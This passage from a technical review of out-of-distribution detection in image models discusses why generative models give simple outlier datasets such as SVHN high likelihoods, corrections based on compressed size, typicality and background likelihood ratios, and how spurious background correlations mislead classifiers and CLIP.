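Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and each Σ is a covariance matrix. For a restricted Glow that stretches space equally for all images, the formula's sign depends only on which dataset has the smaller pixel variance. SVHN has variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in its three colour channels, and CIFAR-10 has 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and variances summed over all positions. The formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN for all model parameters except degenerate ones. When Nalisnick and colleagues pulled the pixel values of both datasets towards mid-grey, their likelihoods rose as predicted.

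The formula gives the direction of the effect, but pixel variance alone seems too weak to explain its size. SVHN's variance is only about 18% below CIFAR-10's, not 75% as in the example. A Gaussian with independent pixels and CIFAR-10's variances would give SVHN a log-likelihood about 0.13 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's, whereas the gap with Glow was 1.08 bits. Most of that gap probably comes from relations between pixels. The single Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 includes correlations between pixels, and its AUROC on SVHN was just 2%.

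### Compressed size as a measure of complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that the likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. They scored a dozen datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest likelihoods, and traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet had the next lowest.

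Serrà and colleagues then varied complexity directly. They started from images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks of 2×2, 4×4 and so on up to 32×32, and enlarged the results back to full size. The likelihood rose at every step. Because only the block size had changed, they attributed the rise to complexity. However, averaging also reduces contrast. The mean of four independent values has a quarter of the variance of one value, so even the 2×2 step reproduces the Gaussian example above, and the images averaged in 32×32 blocks are nearly mid-grey. Since complexity and variance fall together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

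Flat-colour images better separate the effect of single-pixel variance from that of smoothness within each image. Serrà and colleagues drew each image's colour at random from the full range, so pixel values across the dataset have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, compared with about 0.06 in CIFAR-10. If single-pixel variance explained the likelihoods, these images would be less likely than CIFAR-10 photographs, but they are far more likely, which suggests that smoothness is the explanation.

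To measure complexity, Serrà and colleagues compressed each image losslessly and divided the file size in bits by the number of pixel values. They call the result L(x). The compressed file size gives an upper bound on the image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, which would be the ideal measure but can't be computed in general. They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and the more modern FLIF.

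For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compression format. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78. These figures are for all the datasets pooled together, including pure noise and flat colours. Such extremes tend to strengthen a correlation, so it may well be weaker among ordinary photographs.

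On SVHN, Glow's likelihood and PNG file size have almost the same AUROC (8.3% and 7.7%). They differ more on CelebA, whose faces tend to compress slightly better than CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 41.4% for file size) but have slightly lower likelihoods (AUROC 62.1%). So the likelihood contains some information that file size does not.

### Subtracting the complexity

Serrà and colleagues corrected the likelihood by subtracting the compressed size, with both terms in bits per dimension:

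S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S marks an outlier. Every lossless compressor implies a probability distribution in which an image stored in n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so S is a likelihood ratio between a general-purpose image model, the compressor, and a specialised one. A model trained on CIFAR-10 should encode CIFAR-10 images in far fewer bits than the compressor does. It may also encode a simple outlier in few bits, but so does the compressor, so the difference is smaller.

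*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports that a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 needs an average of 3.12 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.13 for SVHN. The lossless compressor FLIF averages 4.19 and 2.93. Subtracting FLIF's figures from PixelCNN's gives outlier scores of −1.07 for CIFAR-10 and −0.80 for SVHN, so SVHN now correctly has the higher score.

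The table gives Serrà and colleagues' AUROCs in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Outlier set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| CelebA | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
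| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction greatly improves the result on SVHN but does little for CIFAR-100, especially with PixelCNN++. SVHN images are so much simpler than CIFAR-10 images that PNG size alone, with its sign reversed, would reach 92.3%, close to the 92.9% that S achieves with PixelCNN++. On this pair, a trained density model therefore barely outperforms file size, provided one knows in advance that the outliers are simple.

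CIFAR-100 images compress about as well as CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 48.3% for PNG size. Because complexity can't separate these datasets, a detector needs information about what the images show, and these density models provide little of it. One could check the compressed sizes of any benchmark pair before using it, although an AUROC near 50% does not rule out other artefacts. Traffic signs differ only moderately from CIFAR-10 in compressed size (AUROC 35.6%), yet S detects them with an AUROC of 93.1% using Glow.

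#### Problems with the corrected score

Even Glow's 73.6% on CIFAR-100 is too high, because Serrà and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images as inliers, and a model usually fits its training images slightly better than new ones. As a result, S separates CIFAR-10's test images from its training images at 61.8% (last row of the table), although both show the same classes. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 73.6% against training images corresponds to about 63% against test images.

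Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, objected that this choice means the results can't be compared with other work. They reran the method with Glow and PNG and got 75.4% on SVHN and 57.3% on CIFAR-100. Most of the drop from 95.0% on SVHN seems to come from the compressor, since Serrà and colleagues' own figure for Glow with PNG is 78.7%. On CIFAR-100 their PNG figure was 68.3%, so the choice of inliers could plausibly account for much of the 11-point gap.

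The correction can also make detection worse. With SVHN as the inlier set, Glow's plain likelihood detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.3%, because the outliers are now the more complex images. Subtracting the PNG size removes part of that advantage and lowers the AUROC to 74.4%.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found a worse failure using JPEG2000. The corrected score detected CIFAR-10 at only 8.1% when SVHN was the inlier set. Subtracting the compressed size one-for-one from the model's code length overcorrects whenever compressed sizes differ more between two datasets than code lengths do.

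With CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, Osada and colleagues got 94.1% on SVHN but 36.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Serrà and colleagues had reported 87.5% on Tiny-ImageNet with Glow and the same compressor. Different ways of shrinking the images may partly explain this disagreement, because likelihood and compressed size both depend on fine detail.

### Would a typicality test help?

One response to the reversal is that high likelihood was never the right criterion. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads slightly more often than tails. The most probable long sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Real sequences nearly always fall in the typical set, where −log p(x) is close to its average value. A typicality test therefore flags images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

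A typicality score would work perfectly in the Gaussian example, where the outliers are far too close to the centre. It also helps to some extent on real images. Serrà and colleagues computed it as the absolute difference between an image's log-likelihood and the average, and with Glow it reached 84.5% on SVHN. Tack and colleagues got a similar 85.9% from their smoothness score, which is also two-sided. The typicality score reached only 57.6% on CIFAR-100 and 45.8% on CelebA.

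Another version of the test measures the length of the vector that a flow computes from an image. If the vector's 3,072 entries are standard Gaussian noise, its length should be close to √3072, or 55.4. Osada and colleagues found that the vector lengths for SVHN images also cluster around 55.4, so the test had an AUROC of 47.9% on them.

Their explanation is that two effects happen to cancel. A flow would place unfamiliar images more than 55.4 from the centre, but it also places simple images closer to the centre. To support the second claim, they smoothed CIFAR-10 images or added noise to them, and found in five flow architectures that vector length falls with complexity. Very simple images end up well inside 55.4, where the test can detect them again. The first claim is harder to check, because nobody can observe where SVHN images would land if they were not simple.

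Theis raises the more basic objection that a genuine inlier should nearly always be typical, but many other images are typical too. With a fair coin, every sequence of a given length is equally probable, so every sequence is typical, including ten tails in a row. For Gaussian noise, a typicality test constrains only the length of the vector, which for an image is roughly its contrast, so the pixels could form any picture.

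### How flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows to see what produces the high likelihoods. Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of its input unchanged, a, and uses it to transform the remaining part, b:

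b → (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

A small neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The sum of the s values is a term in the log-likelihood, so training favours large values. But a large s also magnifies the remainder after the shift, and a large remainder has a low density under the Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only if −t predicts b accurately. As a result, an image gets a high likelihood when the layers can predict its hidden pixels well.

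Many coupling layers in a normalizing flow split an image's pixels into two sets in a checkerboard pattern and use one set to predict the other. The easiest way to predict a pixel is from its immediate neighbours, and this also works on other datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues show that a flow trained only on images of clothing can fill in the missing pixels of handwritten digits almost perfectly. The flow predicts best in large areas of uniform colour, which would explain why it assigns such high likelihoods to simple images.

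To block this shortcut, they made the layers predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, but later layers reconstructed the digits nearly perfectly because the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. Without that information, no network trained on clothing could predict the top of a digit from its bottom half.

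Kirichenko and colleagues then added a narrow bottleneck to the networks inside the layers, so they could no longer simply copy pixels. A flow trained on clothing now gave the digits a lower likelihood than the clothing. The ranking also improved for a flow trained on CelebA faces, but SVHN still received a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

They also trained flows on the features of a classifier pretrained on ImageNet instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, the AUROC on SVHN was 73%, far better than raw-pixel likelihood but well below the roughly 92% that plain MSP reaches on the same pair. Semantic features therefore don't by themselves make likelihood a strong detector.

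Maximum likelihood training evaluates the density only at the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another that has the same value at every training image but is arbitrarily high at any chosen finite set of outliers. Both have the same training likelihood, so the likelihood a model assigns to SVHN images depends on which solutions its architecture favours.

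### Low-level features that all photographs share

The architecture of flows cannot fully explain the reversal, since PixelCNNs show it too and have no coupling layers. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute it more to the images. They argue that natural photographs of every kind share local regularities, such as smooth patches, and that these account for most of the likelihood. If so, models trained on different datasets should rank images in nearly the same way.

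Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of web images. The models ranked images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.96 between the likelihoods of every pair. A crude statistic gives a similar ranking. They compared each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, looked up how common that difference is, and added the results over the image. The rank correlation between this sum and Glow's likelihood was above 0.83.

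Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested texture separately from content. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which record how strong each level of detail is, and phases, which largely determine where the edges and shapes are. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looked more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

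Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh made the point even more directly with a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from neighbours at most three pixels away. They compared it with a full PixelCNN, training both on CIFAR-10. Lower numbers again mean higher likelihood.

| Test images | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
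| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The full model, which uses the rest of the image, needs 0.13 fewer bits than the local model on CIFAR-10 but no fewer on SVHN. The local model cannot represent whole objects, yet it produces a larger reversal than the full model, 1.12 bits against 0.99. Whatever the full model has learned about larger structures reduces the reversal, but local texture has an effect many times larger.

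The explanations based on architecture and on shared features can both be true, because photographs share local regularities and a model's architecture determines how heavily it relies on them. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which work on small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers and trained the result on images of clothing. This version detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 81%, compared with 15% for the ordinary version, but it was a much worse density model, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9.

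#### Removing the shared part

If shared texture causes the reversal, removing its effect should improve detection. Schirrmeister and colleagues tried this in several ways with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set. One method divided the likelihood by that of a second Glow model, trained on Tiny Images. Another used only the last of Glow's three stages, which mostly encodes the overall shape of an image.

| Score | SVHN, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, AUROC (%) |
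|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 8.8 | 51.7 |
| Corrected by PNG size | 75.4 | 57.3 |
| Last stage of Glow only | 92.9 | 60.0 |
| Ratio to a Glow trained on Tiny Images | 93.9 | 66.8 |
| Same ratio, with Tiny Images also as training outliers | 98.6 | 84.5 |

Without outliers in training, the last-stage score and the Tiny Images ratio both bring SVHN above 90%, but none of the repairs brings CIFAR-100 above 67%. The same contrast appears with S. The results in the last row are much better, but they need to be interpreted with care because CIFAR-100 is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, so the training and test outliers came from the same pool.

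Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh used the ratio between their full and local models, which cancels local texture without any extra data. It reached 96.9% on SVHN and 94.9% on CelebA. They left out CIFAR-100 because they thought its classes overlapped with CIFAR-10's, so these results don't show how the ratio handles new classes in similar photographs. Large-scale structure also includes framing and layout, which differ between house numbers, aligned faces and CIFAR-10 photographs. Other researchers have proposed ratios that cancel the background instead.

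### Work since 2024

Theis gives the corrected score a firmer theoretical basis. In his view, both likelihood and typicality answer the wrong question, because they start from the assumption that the image came from the training distribution P. The question is how plausible P is as the source, given the image. He argues for the measure

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity. If S replaces K with the size of a compressed file, it becomes a practical approximation of U. A flat grey image may have a high probability under P, but "always output grey" is a far simpler explanation of it, so U is large.

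Theis writes that the correction by Serrà and colleagues virtually eliminates the reversal. That is fair for simple outliers such as SVHN and MNIST, but a photograph from a new class has no short description that would identify it as an outlier. To detect it, P must assign it a clearly lower probability than a good general model of photographs does, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest that ordinary density models barely do this.

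Osada and colleagues responded to the failures of simple subtraction by treating complexity and the density of a flow's output as two separate variables. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the joint distribution of these variables among inliers. An image then counts as unusual if its combination of the two values is uncommon among inliers, whichever direction it deviates in. With the flow ResFlow and CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, this method reached 93.5% on SVHN, 99.9% on CelebA and 93.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

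These results are strong for a two-variable detector, but they also suggest that a detector can do well on these pairs using appearance alone, especially as Tiny-ImageNet shares several classes with CIFAR-10. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested differences between datasets and leave detecting new kinds of objects to future work.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have since provided an alternative to a single density. A detector can add noise to a test image, restore it with the model, and measure how the result differs from the original. The comparison depends mainly on fine detail when little noise is added, but with more noise the model has to reconstruct larger structures from what it learned in training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) describes several recent detectors that use such reconstructions,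 or errors in filling in missing parts of an image.

Jaziri and colleagues' method, DISC, collects several similarity measures at many noise levels and keeps them as a list instead of merging them into one number. They prove that for any single score, except in degenerate cases, two different outlier distributions exist that produce exactly the same scores as the inliers. The proof constructs these distributions artificially, so it doesn't show that real datasets behave this way. But they also found that standard scores for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, butterflies and handwritten digits overlap heavily with one another, even when each group separates well from the original CIFAR-10 images.

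Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors and can also identify the type of outlier. DISC addresses one weakness of likelihood, which is that abundant fine texture can outweigh everything else, but it does not remove the confound from the test data. Jaziri and colleagues treat each dataset or corruption as a separate type, so a detector can distinguish butterflies from handwritten digits by texture or colour alone, just as it can distinguish either from CIFAR-10.

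## Backgrounds that decide the outlier score

In most photographs, the background takes up more of the frame than the object. Density models add up a contribution from every pixel, so the background can affect their scores more than the object does. A classifier trained on photographs that show each class in a typical setting can learn to treat the setting as a sign of the class. It may then accept a new kind of object in that setting with high confidence.

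### Background pixels in a likelihood

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a PixelCNN++ on the clothing images of FashionMNIST and found the usual reversal, in which the model gives handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothing. The correlation between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85. When they plotted each pixel's contribution to the likelihood, the black area around the object dominated the total.

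A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that, in a 784-pixel image, the model uses 0.015 bits to encode a black background pixel, 5 bits for a garment pixel and 7 bits for a digit pixel, because digits were not in its training data. A garment that fills half the frame then takes 1,966 bits. A digit that fills a fifth of the frame takes 1,108 bits, so it has a much higher likelihood, even though each pixel of its strokes is harder to predict.

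Backgrounds also matter in colour photographs, although these rarely have a black border. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) compares the CIFAR-10 images to which another kind of generative model assigned the highest and lowest likelihoods. Images with dull backgrounds tended to receive higher likelihoods than those with strong contrast.

### Subtracting a background model

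Ren and colleagues treat an image as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and assume that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

Only the second factor should matter for detecting a new class. But nobody has marked which pixels belong to which part, so the method removes the background indirectly. It trains a second model, with the same architecture, on noisy copies of the training images. To make these copies, Ren and colleagues pick pixels at random with probability μ and replace each with a different random value. Rates between 10% and 20% usually worked well. The noise should destroy the shapes of objects but preserve general statistics, such as how much of an image is black. The outlier score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

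LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p₀ is the model trained on noisy images, and a low score marks an outlier. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels, and the score measures only how much better the first model predicts the object. Suppose that p₀ needs 7 bits for any object pixel in the example above. The garment's score is then 392 × (7 − 5), or 784 bits, while the digit's is zero. Ren and colleagues similarly found that the digits' scores were close to zero and those of the clothing were mostly positive.

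The background cannot cancel exactly. A model trained on images with a tenth of all pixels replaced assigns some probability to other values at black pixels, so each black pixel in a clean image takes about 0.15 extra bits to encode. In the example, this adds about 60 bits to the garment's score and 95 to the digit's. That is too little to change their order, but it could matter if the difference between the objects were smaller. Serrà and colleagues also point out that the method needs both models to capture the background equally well.

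The table gives the AUROCs in per cent. In the last row, the second model is also trained with a penalty on large weights, which discourages it from memorising its training images.

| Score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Ratio, noise only | 97.3 | 93.1 |
| Ratio, noise and weight penalty | 99.4 | 93.0 |

Ren and colleagues chose the noise rate and penalty using other outliers, which were images of letters for the first pair and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the second. They also trained a classifier to tell clean clothing images from noisy ones, but its AUROC on the digits was only 45.5%. The noisy images therefore help estimate what to subtract, but they are poor substitutes for real outliers.

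The improvement on the first pair is good evidence that black pixels caused the reversal. The result on SVHN is harder to interpret because "background" in this method means any statistic that remains after noise is added, including smoothness, and not just the scenery behind an object. Ren and colleagues first developed the method for DNA sequences, where the background statistic is the share of the letters G and C. They did not test it on two similar photograph collections. A comparable ratio, which used a Glow model trained on Tiny Images as the background model, did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN, so a high score on SVHN does not imply that the score left after subtraction identifies new objects.

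Like the correction for compressed size, this subtraction can make detection worse. *Resultant* (2024) derives how much it changes the average gap between inliers and outliers:

change in gap = E_outlier[log p₀(x)] − E_inlier[log p₀(x)]

The gap therefore grows only if the second model gives outliers a higher average log-likelihood than inliers. That happens when the outliers have simpler backgrounds, but the opposite should happen with SVHN as the inlier set and CIFAR-10 as the outlier set. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes p₀ as a stand-in for the unknown distribution of outliers. This description shows the same limitation, since the method depends on a guess about what the outliers will look like.

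### Familiar backgrounds without a familiar object

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied the problem in classifiers. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto water or land scenes from Places, and the classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the correlation r, the share of waterbirds on water and of landbirds on land in the training set. The background does not predict the bird type at r = 0.5, and it matches the bird type in 90% of training images at r = 0.9.

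The main outlier set contains land and water scenes without birds, taken from the Places dataset. Ming and colleagues call these "spurious" outliers because they share only the background with the inliers. For comparison, Ming and colleagues used three ordinary outlier sets. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score in per cent, averaged over four runs of a ResNet-18.

| Outlier set | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
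|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| iSUN | 19.7 | 43.2 | 57.4 |
| LSUN | 22.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 |
| SVHN | 15.3 | 25.5 | 43.9 |

The classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, which is strong evidence that it used the background. The effect of r on the first row is less certain, because the FPR95 had a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs and hardly changed between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9. About 60% of the scenes were also accepted as in-distribution at r = 0.5, where the background didn't help classify the birds, so a learned correlation can't be the only problem. The scenes come from the same collection as the inliers' backgrounds, so they also share much of their low-level appearance.

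The Waterbirds outliers are empty scenes, so this experiment doesn't test a new object on a familiar background. Ming and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits comes closer to that test. They trained a classifier to tell zeros from ones, where each digit had two usual background colours, and used other digits on the same colours as outliers. As the share of training digits on their usual colours rose from 50% to 70% and then 90%, the FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and then 30.5%.

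They also trained a classifier to recognise grey hair in CelebA, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. Of the bald men used as outliers, 71.3% passed as inliers, compared with 5.6% of SVHN images. Lowering the correlation between gender and hair colour to 0.7 reduced the share of bald men who passed only to 70.2%. Photographs of bald men resemble the training photographs in almost every way, so they would probably be hard to detect even without that correlation.

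#### Detectors that do well only on unfamiliar backgrounds

Ming and colleagues compared five detectors on Waterbirds at r = 0.7. The Gram score measures how far the correlations between a network's feature channels fall outside their usual range in the training data. The table again gives FPR95 in per cent.

| Detector | Land and water scenes | Mean of SVHN, LSUN and iSUN |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7 | 47.5 |
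| ODIN | 77.3 | 34.1 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 | 0.8 |
| Gram | 58.3 | 0.7 |

The Mahalanobis score detects the ordinary outlier sets almost perfectly, but it classifies more than two thirds of the birdless scenes that share the inliers' backgrounds as inliers. The ordinary sets differ from Waterbirds in format, framing and texture, and both feature-based scores use early layers that respond to such differences. Their near-perfect results on these sets are therefore poor evidence that they can detect when a bird is missing.

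Ming and colleagues also give a theoretical account of the failure, using a two-class problem in which both the object and the background have Gaussian features. If an outlier's object provides no evidence for either class, the probability of the first class depends only on the background:

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(2βs + log(η / (1 − η)))

Here σ is the logistic function, s is the strength of the background signal, β is fixed by the training data and η is the share of the first class. With equal classes, a background for which 2βs = 4.6 gives the outlier a confidence of 99%. Ming and colleagues prove that a classifier with this flaw can be optimal in every training environment if there are no more environments than background features. Training on a few environments therefore does not guarantee that a network will ignore background features.

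### Training classifiers to ignore the background

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to break the link between background and class during training. They call the background a "nuisance", z, and give each training image of class y the weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

For Waterbirds with equal classes and r = 0.9, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The four combinations of bird and background then count equally in the training loss, and the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

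Weighting may be enough for scores that use the classifier's output, such as MSP and energy. For distance scores, the features can still contain information about the background, which makes outliers in familiar settings look closer to the inliers. Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty on the mutual information between the background and the combination of features and class. They compute it on the weighted data because bird and background are correlated in the original data, where the penalty would also remove useful information about the bird.

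On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, weighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 82.1% to 86.9%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points on each figure. Ming and colleagues had tried five methods designed to generalise across environments, and the best reached 82.9%, compared with 81.0% for their ordinary training. Zhang and Ranganath think these methods failed partly because each background formed its own environment, so doing well on the water images does not restrict how the network treats land.

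An improvement of under five points still leaves many errors. Zhang and Ranganath also found that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to generate the composites. The penalty was less consistent than the weighting. It did not help distance-based detection on coloured digits, and its results on CelebA varied widely at the highest correlation. Even with the penalty, a network's features retained some information about the background.

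Their method also requires someone to identify the nuisance beforehand, though not necessarily to label it. Detection was about as good when Zhang and Ranganath used the outer border of each Waterbirds image instead of its background label. This builds on *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which used the areas outside the lungs as the nuisance when training a network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays.

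Another option is to change the training images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a system that cuts out objects, fills the holes they leave, and recombines objects and backgrounds at random to train a classifier. The goal is more reliable classification, but the same images could also train an outlier detector.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use background regions as artificial outliers. They apply a trained classifier to each region of an image and treat the region as background if the classifier gives the correct class a probability below 10% for CIFAR-10 or 1% for CIFAR-100. They then fine-tune the network to respond weakly to these regions. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, but many of their outlier sets, such as LSUN,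 SUN and Places365, consist of scenes. A weaker response to backgrounds should help on scenes even if the network gets no better at detecting a new kind of animal against a background like those in its training images.

This approach also depends on finding the background correctly. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises related methods for using the same cut-off for every image, which can mislabel parts of the object as background. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) criticises such methods for ignoring that some background regions contribute more to training than others.

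### Pretrained networks and vision-language models

Researchers now often use networks pretrained on large image collections, and these networks need not learn a small dataset's correlations. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve detectors on five datasets with misleading cues. The paper's method, SPROD, averages the features of each class and finds the training images that lie closer to another class's average. These often have an unusual background, so SPROD gives them a separate average. It then scores a test image by its distance to the nearest average. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for four of the detectors.

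| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 |

Waterbirds looks almost solved here, at least for distance scores. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, which suggests that the network learned some of its reliance on backgrounds from the biased training set. The artificial datasets may also be too easy, because the outliers in Waterbirds and UrbanCars lack the main object. Animals MetaCoCo uses real photographs of animals in eight kinds of setting and holds out two animals as outliers, so it tests new objects on familiar backgrounds. On this set, SPROD is only 2.4 points ahead of MSP, and its FPR95 is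 70.1%.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, also does well on Waterbirds. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) tests it on the same empty scenes, and Zohrabi and colleagues give its AUROC as 98.4%. They point out that this test reveals little about learned correlations, because CLIP was not trained on the biased training set.

CLIP still has background biases. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested it on videos that show a person performing one action against a background associated with another. CLIP predicted the person's action 4.3% of the time and the background's action 15.1% of the time. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a similar bias towards trains in images with railway tracks and suggests that CLIP's training data often showed the two together.

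In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied how backgrounds affect the confidence of two CLIP models and SigLIP, a similar model. They used the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, to decide which Waterbirds images a model should decline to classify. With two classes, the margin ranks images exactly as MSP does. When they set the threshold to accept about 80% of all images, the acceptance rate was 13 to 22 percentage points lower for the worst-affected combination of bird and background. They also placed the same birds on different backgrounds, with swaps between backgrounds of the same type as a control, and confirmed that the background changes the margin.

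Using the highest logit instead of the margin narrowed the gap to 4–6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 object categories in six contexts, it raised the error rate by about 4 points and did not consistently narrow the gap. Sahoo and colleagues tested only known classes, so their results cover inliers that a detector might wrongly reject but not new objects that it might wrongly accept.

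### Snakes in hands and cars on race tracks

Taking inliers and outliers from one dataset doesn't remove background bias. Ahmed and Courville built held-out-class tests from groups of related ImageNet classes, including nine kinds of snake and ten kinds of car. They noticed that most photographs of ringneck snakes show them in human hands, because the snakes are small, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could flag these classes as unusual without recognising the snake or the car. This is one reason Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out each class in turn.

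Their results don't settle whether detectors took this shortcut. MSP had an average precision of 20.2% for ringneck snakes, compared with a mean of 18.6% across the nine snakes. For race cars it had 22.5%, compared with a mean of 21.5% across the ten cars. ODIN had a larger advantage on race cars, 27.1% against a mean of 22.5%, but its race car results had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs. Covering the hands or replacing the race tracks in the test images would test this more directly.

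High classification accuracy doesn't rule out such shortcuts. Ahmed and Courville also hid a random 16×16 square near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training image, where the object usually is. Accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, while the average precision of MSP on held-out classes fell by half a point. That drop is within the variation between runs, but the higher accuracy did not make the network better at detecting new classes.

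## Recognising which dataset an image came from

The way people collect a dataset gives it many regularities, such as typical backgrounds. Together they form a signature that a classifier can often use to tell which dataset an image came from. This signature can include differences in subject matter as well as low-level artefacts, so a classifier's success at this task doesn't show which it used.

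### How collection leaves a signature

Collectors first choose where to look for images. YFCC consists of photographs uploaded to Flickr, while WIT's images come from Wikipedia and ImageNet's from search engines. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) use the term "selection bias" for a dataset's tendency to contain certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search.

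Annotators or software then decide which images to keep and how to label them. DataComp, a collection of a billion captioned web images, includes only images that resemble those in ImageNet and that match their captions according to CLIP. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) suggest in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* that the first filter favours pictures of a single object and the second favours certain types of image, such as those containing text. Labels also vary because annotators may use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

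*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) attributes "capture bias" to the device and to the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting.

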